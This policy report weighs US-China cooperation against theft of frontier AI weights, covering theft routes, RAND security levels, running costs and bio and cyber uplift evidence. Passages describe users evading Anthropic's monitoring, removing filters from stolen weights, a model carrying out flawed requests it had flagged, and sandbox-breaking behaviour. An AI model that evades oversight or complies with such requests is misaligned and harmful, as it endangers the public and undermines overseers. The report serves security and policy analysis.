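# Cooperation between rival powers to keep stolen frontier AI models from terrorists and criminals

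## What is the question, and what are model weights?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. The two governments are rivals in trade, military power and AI. But both may fear that a terrorist group or a criminal gang could steal such a model and use it to attack computer systems or help make a biological weapon. The question is whether that fear is strong enough to make them cooperate, as a similar fear about nuclear material once led the United States and Russia to do.

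In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this a significant and little-noticed outcome of that month's summit in Beijing. But Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, and he doubted that the two sides would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (TechRadar, *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*).

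Beijing used similar language. That September, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and named two American models as dangers to China. In November President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Washington had tightened its curbs on China's access to AI technology only days earlier.

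### What the weights are, and what a copy is worth

A large language model works by doing a very long calculation. The computer turns the user's text into a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, repeats this kind of step through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. This can be written as y = f(x, w), where x is the input, y is the output, f is the fixed set of steps in the calculation, and w is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The weights start out roughly random. The developer runs the calculation on enormous quantities of text, measures how far each output was from the right one, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the result as billions of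 numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge.

So most of what a developer gets for the money it spends on chips, electricity, data and researchers is stored in a set of files. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Anyone who has those files and enough suitable computers can run the model without an account or permission, and the developer doesn't see the questions or the answers. The holder can also pass on as many copies as they like and train the model further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. But a copy doesn't come with the computers or the staff who know how to run the model well. It also doesn't improve when the developer releases a successor, so a thief who wants to stay at the frontier has to steal the new model too.

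Copying also leaves the original in place. The company still has all its files and its service runs as usual, so it may never learn of the theft unless it noticed the intrusion or the outgoing data. Returning the weights doesn't undo the theft, because a thief who returns or deletes one copy may have kept another. A duty to report thefts only helps when the developer detects them. California now requires developers to report the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident", according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes.

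Theft is a worry only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret and offer access only through their own services or to selected partners. Claude Mythos, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, set off much of the diplomacy of 2026. In April Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to a group of organisations that could use the model to repair their systems. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the group included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and Chinese companies release almost all of their models this way. One of them, Moonshot, says that its strongest model, Kimi K3, still trails the best American closed models overall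 but beats some of them at particular tasks.

### Theft, misuse, distillation and download

People who talk about keeping AI models from terrorists may have any of four things in mind, and the remedies have little in common.

Stealing weights means obtaining a copy of files that the developer meant to keep secret. The thief can then use all of the model's capabilities, and the developer has no control over that copy. Developers can guard against theft with computer security, checks on staff, and limits on how many people and machines can access the weights.

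A user of a hosted model sends requests through an account to the company's computers and receives answers, while the weights stay on those computers. The company can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them and close the account. In 2026, Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." CBS News reports that the company banned the accounts, passed on what it knew about them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could not have done any of this if the same people had been running a stolen copy on their own machines.

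In distillation, someone asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities, usually unevenly, without taking its weights. The distiller also needs a model to start from and the means to train it, so the method suits a competing company better than a gang. A developer can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer can ask, but it cannot stop selling answers altogether.

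Anyone can download an open-weight model without breaking in, because the developer has published the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a July 2024 report by the Biden administration, which noted that people can modify and use such models without the developer's knowledge or control. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems inclined to stop developers from publishing weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models have "geostrategic value", and they give China a way to spread its technology abroad. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

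Public statements often don't distinguish between these. Bessent's phrase about groups that "get a hold of" models could cover a theft, a download or a fraudulent account. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of "AI theft" among the irritants between the two countries, which could mean copied files or distillation. The vagueness has practical consequences. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident, and whether a stolen model would be one.

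The four also affect one another. If anyone can download an open-weight model that is nearly as dangerous as the best closed one, a criminal gains little by stealing the closed one. The thief's gain is the difference between the two, which grows or shrinks with every open or closed release.

### The rival powers and the third parties

The rival powers are mainly the United States and China, because they have the leading models and so most of what is worth stealing. In March 2026 the American Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that her agencies regard China as the most capable competitor in AI (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Russia builds no model of that rank, but it matters because it was America's partner in the nuclear precedent and because many of the gangs that extort money through cyberattacks work from its territory.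 Western governments say the Russian authorities tolerate them.

In this report, a non-state actor is a terrorist group, a criminal organisation or an individual not acting for a government. Most cases are easy to classify. Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and gangs that hold hospitals' computers to ransom are non-state actors. North Korea is a state, even though it steals cryptocurrency, probably 2 billion dollars' worth in 2025 according to Gabbard. Other cases are harder. A hacker may work both for an intelligence service and for himself, and a government may tolerate a gang that robs only foreigners. If such a hacker or gang obtained a frontier model, the government might not know, or might prefer not to say, on whose behalf they held it.

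### The argument in five steps

The case for cooperation runs as follows.

1. Non-state actors could obtain the weights of a frontier model. They might steal them from the developer. They might also get them through an onward leak, in which a state steals the weights and the copy then passes to a non-state actor by accident, theft or design.
2. With those weights they could do grave harm, above all through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The measure of this is uplift: the increase in what a group can do with the model, compared with what it could do without it.
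3. Both powers would suffer from such harm, whichever country the model came from.
4. Each power's safety depends partly on the other's security, because a copy that leaks in one country can serve for an attack on the other.
5. Both powers therefore gain by cooperating to keep the weights out of such hands, even while they remain rivals in everything else.

The first two steps are claims about what particular groups can do, and technical evidence can support or refute them. If gangs cannot run a frontier model, or can do little new with it, the two governments have nothing to cooperate on.

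The claim that both powers would suffer is probably the safest of the five. A pandemic would not stop at a border, and both economies run on vulnerable software. In May Lawder reported that officials feared criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system, and that the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to repair their software. In his September article, as summarized in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that AI lowers the skill and cost needed for sophisticated cyberattacks, and that this can pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

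But cooperation depends on what governments fear. There is some evidence that Beijing shares Washington's fear of third parties, but more that it fears Washington. The attackers in Chen's article are mostly foreign intelligence agencies and "hostile forces" that spread rumours against the Communist Party, and published accounts of the article contain little about terrorists with a stolen model. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that Beijing treats AI safety as a matter of rivalry and not as a shared humanitarian mission. However, the Chinese account of the Washington summit later that month, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

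The dependence in step 4 is probably uneven as well. Chinese companies publish most of their weights, so a thief has less reason to break into them. The United States has to worry about any strong model that a Chinese company keeps closed, and about any American weights that Chinese spies might have stolen and failed to guard in China. China's exposure is simpler, because the closed models that its minister finds most alarming are on the servers of American companies.

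The conclusion does not follow logically from the other steps. Two governments can fear the same thing and each decide to deal with it at home, and either may suspect that working together would help the other side more. American senators disagreed about this in May, but not along party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican, favoured talks, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought they would probably involve the theft of intellectual property and said that "we're more competing than cooperating".

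The United States and Russia once acted on reasoning of this kind. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle its former enemy's weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Both governments feared that terrorists or smugglers would get hold of poorly guarded warheads or fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb). Between 2010 and 2016, heads of government met at four nuclear security summits to keep such material out of terrorists' hands.

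## How could a criminal or terrorist group obtain and run a stolen frontier model?

To use a stolen model, a group needs a copy of the weights, computers powerful enough to run them, and people who can keep the system working. The weights are the hardest of these to get. Developers of closed models keep them on guarded servers, either their own or a cloud provider's, and the files are so large that moving them out takes time and may set off an alarm.

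### Intruders and insiders

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty specialists from government, security companies and AI laboratories on how someone might steal a model's weights. It listed 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets.

A company has to guard against all of these, because strong protection in one place doesn't close a gap in another. The weights may be safe in the data centre while a researcher keeps a second copy on a laptop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this still happens at some laboratories, though probably less and less.

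The size of the files helps the defender because large files take longer to copy. Copying a terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes about 22 hours over a line that carries 100 million bits per second, but three months if the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one million bits per second. RAND recommends that companies that want protection against states build such limits into the hardware. But the specialists disagreed about them. Some thought the limits would prevent theft with little disruption to normal work, while others said they would not stop a thief and would badly hamper legitimate use.

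For a gang or a terrorist organisation, an insider is probably the most realistic way to get a model's weights, because a group that lacks technical skill can bribe or threaten an employee, or find one who sympathises with it. An employee who can plug in a drive may be able to copy the weights without using the network. RAND's specialists generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about what to do. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

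### Partners who hold a copy

Developers sometimes give copies of a model's weights to customers or researchers, and the weights are then only as safe as the least careful holder keeps them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the files apparently came from people the developer had allowed to have them, so nobody had to break in. RAND counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

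Hackers have twice broken into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for other firms. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October 2026 and blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money. Those intruders reached partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. On 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) and the business magazine Inc. Russia both list model weights among the data affected.

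These reports don't identify the owners of the weights. Fireworks mainly offers open models, so many of the files were probably versions customers had adapted for their own use. Some may have been valuable and unpublished, but nothing suggests that the thieves got a model comparable to Claude Mythos.

Outsiders used Mythos in April 2026, weeks after Anthropic decided to withhold it from the public. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes a group interested in unreleased models. One member had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a contractor, and the group used details from a data breach at another company, Mercor, to guess where Mythos was. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group could send requests to Mythos, but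 no one has reported that the group obtained the weights.

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights have come to light. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a closed frontier model, because such a theft can go unnoticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

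### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most people now use to discuss this problem. The scale sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the resources and skill behind them. For each category, it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a company could probably stop attacks of that category and every weaker one.

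| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobby hackers, or more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and skilled groups that make only a moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3: attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
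| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; the top states can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of cases that matter most to them |

Criminals and terrorists mostly fall into OC3 or below, so a laboratory at SL3 should be able to keep them out. SL2 is not enough, partly because it does not cover insiders. Reaching SL3 means letting fewer people access the weights, limiting them to software that makes copying hard, watching for unusual behaviour, and building two independent layers of defence.

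But OC3 is a very mixed category. RAND's researchers asked the specialists to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each kind of attack was for each category, and gave each category the score of its most capable member. For many of the digital attacks, that member is presumably a leading criminal gang, so a terrorist organisation will usually do worse than the OC3 score implies.

The scores also refer to a single operation, but laboratories face many, and a thief has to succeed only once, at any one of several laboratories. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2 percent chance per attempt and 50 attempts, that is 64 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and real attempts aren't independent, since a laboratory that survives one attack may fix the weakness before the next.

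Outsiders can't easily tell which security level the laboratories have reached. *Security* says that this is "of course not publicly stated anywhere" and gives the speaker's own estimate. Anthropic came fairly close to a public claim in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It said that these should stop most criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but made no such claim about the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That would be roughly SL3, except against some insiders, and it is the company's own assessment. Chinese companies have few closed models to protect, so they have less reason to publish such claims.

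American legislators don't seem to know much more. Alper reports that at the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could eliminate the American lead.

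RAND's categories also date from 2024, and AI may have changed what each kind of attacker can do. Sella Nevo, who led the work, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A gang with a strong model might attack with the skill that RAND expected only from a state, in which case SL3 would no longer be enough to stop it.

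There may be no adequate defence yet against the strongest states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available, at least for a system connected to the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first version of detailed requirements for that level. For now, it seems prudent to assume that a great power could steal most models it badly wanted.

### When a state loses what it stole

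A criminal or terrorist group that cannot break into a laboratory might still obtain its model's weights from a state that has stolen them. An official of that state might sell a copy, hackers might break into its intelligence service, or its government might give a copy to a group it sponsors. The original developer's defences cannot help at that point, so protection depends on how well the state guards its copy.

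No public case of this involves a frontier model, but a well-known one involves hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced it had tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. It tried to auction them but attracted few bids. On 14 April 2017 it published a large set of them for anyone to use. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files.

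One of the NSA tools exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the tools were published, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May WannaCry began to spread through the same flaw, locking people's files and demanding payment. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and private estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about 4 billion. On 27 June NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data, spread from Ukraine with the help of the same tool. RAND puts its cost at more than 10 billion dollars.

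One of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies failed to keep its own cyberweapons secret, and a global attack followed only four weeks after they were published. The damage also spread across rival countries. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, Russia's interior ministry and Chinese petrol stations, and NotPetya hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. This is evidence that rival powers would all suffer from such a leak.

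The case is weaker evidence about terrorists and criminals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, though North Korea and Russia denied responsibility. If the accusations were right, states carried out the two costliest attacks that used the leaked tools. Criminals also used the tools, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but with much smaller effects.

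The NSA's leaked tools were small and ran on ordinary computers, so anyone could use them at once, whereas a frontier model needs expensive machines. But Microsoft's patch made the Windows tool useless against any computer that had installed it, and no patch can do that to a model. Even if software companies fixed every weakness the model had found, its holders could use it to look for new ones.

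### The computers and the people

Mistral reports that its model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 gigabytes. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold them in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplications. A standard AI server contains eight accelerators. With 141 gigabytes each, they have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which is enough for the weights and leaves 78 gigabytes for the text that the model is working on. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need two such servers.

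At 3 to 5 dollars an hour per accelerator, renting eight costs 24 to 40 dollars an hour, or roughly 17,500 to 29,000 dollars for a month of continuous use. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, as could many terrorist organisations. It is also tiny compared with the cost of training a model. RAND cites estimates of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. According to RAND, this difference makes the weights very attractive to thieves, because the remaining barrier to misuse is low for anyone who has them.

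The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so Mythos or its successors might need one server like this or a dozen, and the cost would rise in proportion. Even at ten times the price, a syndicate could probably pay for a few weeks of use.

The thief also has to know how the parts of the model fit together. RAND says this design is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adds that some technical know-how can leak in a brief conversation. Still, somebody has to set up the machines and fix what breaks. Criminal groups that already run large computer operations could recruit people to do this. A small terrorist cell would find that much harder, and would more likely depend on someone else to run the model.

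A group that rents servers also leaves traces. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The owners can ask customers who they are and shut down machines, which gives governments another chance to stop the group after the theft. Governments lose that chance if the group buys its own hardware or takes over someone else's.

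### Why steal the weights at all?

Most criminals who want to use a frontier model can buy access to one for far less than it would cost to steal and run it. In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence, the Google unit that tracks hackers, found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. At that discount, a 200-dollar monthly subscription costs 6 dollars. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account.

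Other criminals and state-linked groups steal computing power. They break into companies' rented cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense. John Hultquist, the unit's chief analyst, said both kinds of theft had grown considerably in 2026, and that one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States.

This market probably explains what the Fireworks thieves were after. The company believes that they acted for money and may have wanted to sell access to language models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. The breaches were part of a wave of attacks on platforms for AI developers that the security company Wiz called "Black October". TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the attackers aimed to steal login credentials. They also got some weights, but there is no sign so far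 that they were looking for them. A gang that writes fraudulent emails or ordinary malware has little reason to spend months stealing a terabyte of weights and then hire engineers to run the model.

For anyone with more serious plans, however, the developer's monitoring is a drawback, and a replacement account comes with the same safeguards. The people who got into Mythos, one of the strongest hacking tools in the world, apparently understood this. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they avoided hacking and gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them.

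With the weights, they would not have needed to hold back. Being able to use a model without being monitored or cut off matters most to a group that needs it for weeks of the kind of work developers look for, such as preparing a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Few groups want to do such things, and fewer could steal a frontier model. Some of these groups may settle for an open-weight model, which gives them the same privacy without theft.

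The group that steals the weights need not be the one that uses them. Ransomware gangs often copy a victim's files and threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. An AI company's weights would be an obvious target for this extortion, and the gang would not need any accelerators to run the model. If the company refused to pay and the gang published the weights, a terrorist group could download them.

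## How much harm could such a group do with it?

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, because the whole attack takes place on computers. With a biological weapon, it can only advise people, who then have to do the laboratory work. So a stolen model would probably help more with cyberattacks, and sooner, but the worst harm it might contribute to is biological.

### Novices in a laboratory

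The best public evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Half could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, four hours a day, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group they came from.

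The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 internet users did (6.6 percent), as did four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent). The ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the internet group's actual rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

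Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. On the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users of AI did no better than lighter ones.

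A factor of 1.4 can matter if enough groups try. Suppose ten groups each have a 1 percent chance of making a weapon. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 percent, and it rises to 13.2 percent if AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4. The number of groups and their 1 percent chance are invented, and a factor estimated for single tasks may not apply to a whole project.

The trial is decent evidence that a chatbot from 2025 could not turn a beginner into a virologist over a summer. It is much weaker evidence about a model stolen in late 2026, because models have improved since and a determined group could practise for years. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the participants were given a laboratory and materials and did not need to hide. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

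### People who already know some biology

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

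In June 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the version announced in April. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards, the version a thief would want, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

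The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant-disease specialist, but two of the other three pairs produced better plans than any of them. The graders guessed that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

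Six pairs is a small sample, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model's answers were too optimistic and that it often identified a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. Anthropic also found that people with more expertise got more help from the model. This suggests that a stolen model would be most useful to groups with more expertise than a typical terrorist cell.

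Later models have not changed this assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, again gives CB-1 but not CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding on Mythos 5.2, released in November, that no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have met the threshold. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to that threshold, which covers new weapons.

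In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of possible biological misuse by actual users, including work on bird flu and on toxins. The users were all working scientists, most with links to a state, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calls it "an incredibly nuanced situation" because the same research can lead to a vaccine.

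So the disclosure is not evidence that terrorists are building biological weapons with AI, and Anthropic itself says the cases do not show an imminent threat. But they illustrate how much the safeguards matter. The company's filters blocked the bird flu researcher's requests on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones, which helped mainly with clerical work. The filters let most of the work on toxins through because they screen for known weapons and this research also had medical uses. Someone with the weights could remove the filters.

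### What knowledge did not supply

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, had far more money and scientific training than most terrorist groups. It had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories, and members with advanced degrees, including one trained in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to kill people in and around Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax. Nobody is known to have died from these attempts.

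In 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo sect spread what it believed was a deadly agent from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. Years later, scientists examined a sample and found a strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines, which doesn't cause the disease in people. The sect's attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 were deadlier, killing more than 20 people and injuring thousands, though far fewer died than it had hoped.

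Aum's members could read the scientific literature, but they lacked dangerous starting material, practised skill, and a reliable way to check what they had made. They also worked in secret for a leader who expected success, so they could not show their results to an outside expert who might have told them they had failed.

A model without safeguards could partly fill the role of that expert. Anthropic found that a cell in northern Yemen had used Claude in a similar way, to write guidance software, and had test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. But a model that is too optimistic and goes along with flawed plans has some of the same faults as Aum. A model also cannot supply the material or the hands-on skill. Laboratory equipment and services are cheaper and easier to get than in the 1990s, so these obstacles are probably smaller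 now, but they remain.

### Attacks on computers

There is already evidence of harm from real cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that criminals, whom it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, used Claude to steal data from companies and threaten to publish it. In one case they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. All of these criminals used models weaker than Mythos, through accounts that Anthropic could monitor and close.

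Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the work they give the model, rather than in technical skill.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures what a model can do without human help. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the first version of Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before. In May the institute reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

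Such a simulation, known as a cyber range, shows whether a model can choose a long series of actions and recover from mistakes, but not whether it could do so against people trying to stop it. The institute's range had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of alerting someone in a real network, the whole attack would go unnoticed only 19 percent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

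But an alarm only helps if somebody responds before the attack is over, which is difficult when the attack takes three hours on a Sunday night. Many organisations have nobody watching for alarms at all. The range is therefore a fairly good guide to attacks on small, badly defended networks, but a poor guide to attacks on a major bank.

OpenAI made a stronger claim in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest category in its safety rules. The April 2025 version of the rules reserves this category for models that can attack well-defended, important systems without human help, either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many of them or by devising a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber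 requests.

If OpenAI's classification is right, strong defences are less of an obstacle than they could be based on the range results alone, but the classification rests largely on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. In the same month, Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The companies could both be right, because they were judging different models by different rules.

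Defenders can use these models too, and usually get them first. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to repair its browser, Firefox. One of its engineers says that each round left fewer and subtler flaws, but that Mythos 5.2 still found about twice as many as the version before. If a thief steals last year's model, the best flaws it finds may therefore already be fixed in updated software. Anyone who hasn't installed the updates remains exposed, as the victims of WannaCry were in 2017.

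### Who would want to?

Most criminals have good reasons to avoid a catastrophe. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, banks and exchanges that still work, and police who have other priorities. In May 2021 an attack by the DarkSide gang led to the closure of the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast for several days. The gang then announced that "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society", and soon afterwards said it was shutting down.

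Criminals can still do great damage by accident. In February 2024 a gang attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical payments. The gang wanted a ransom and got $22 million, but the attack also left pharmacies struggling to fill prescriptions for weeks and exposed the data of about 190 million people. With a stronger model, such a gang could attack more companies at once, and might disrupt an essential service before realizing what it had done.

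Few terrorist groups have seriously tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons. Aum did, al-Qaeda set up a small anthrax project in Afghanistan before 2001, and Islamic State has shown some interest. Most other groups have had political aims, or supporters they did not want to lose, and a contagious disease would kill those supporters too. For now, the people most likely to get a stolen model want money, and those who want mass death would struggle to use it. The danger grows if a gang passes the weights to terrorists, or if a better model makes up for more of what terrorists lack.

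### Would both powers suffer?

A contagious disease released by terrorists would almost certainly harm both rivals. China reported the first cases of Covid-19 to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case about three weeks later. More than a million Americans died. China kept its own deaths low for most of three years, at great economic cost. When it lifted its restrictions in December 2022, probably more than a million people died within a few months, according to outside researchers. One country could fare better than the other in a pandemic, but neither could count on avoiding it. Toxins and diseases that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, would instead mainly harm the place the terrorists chose.

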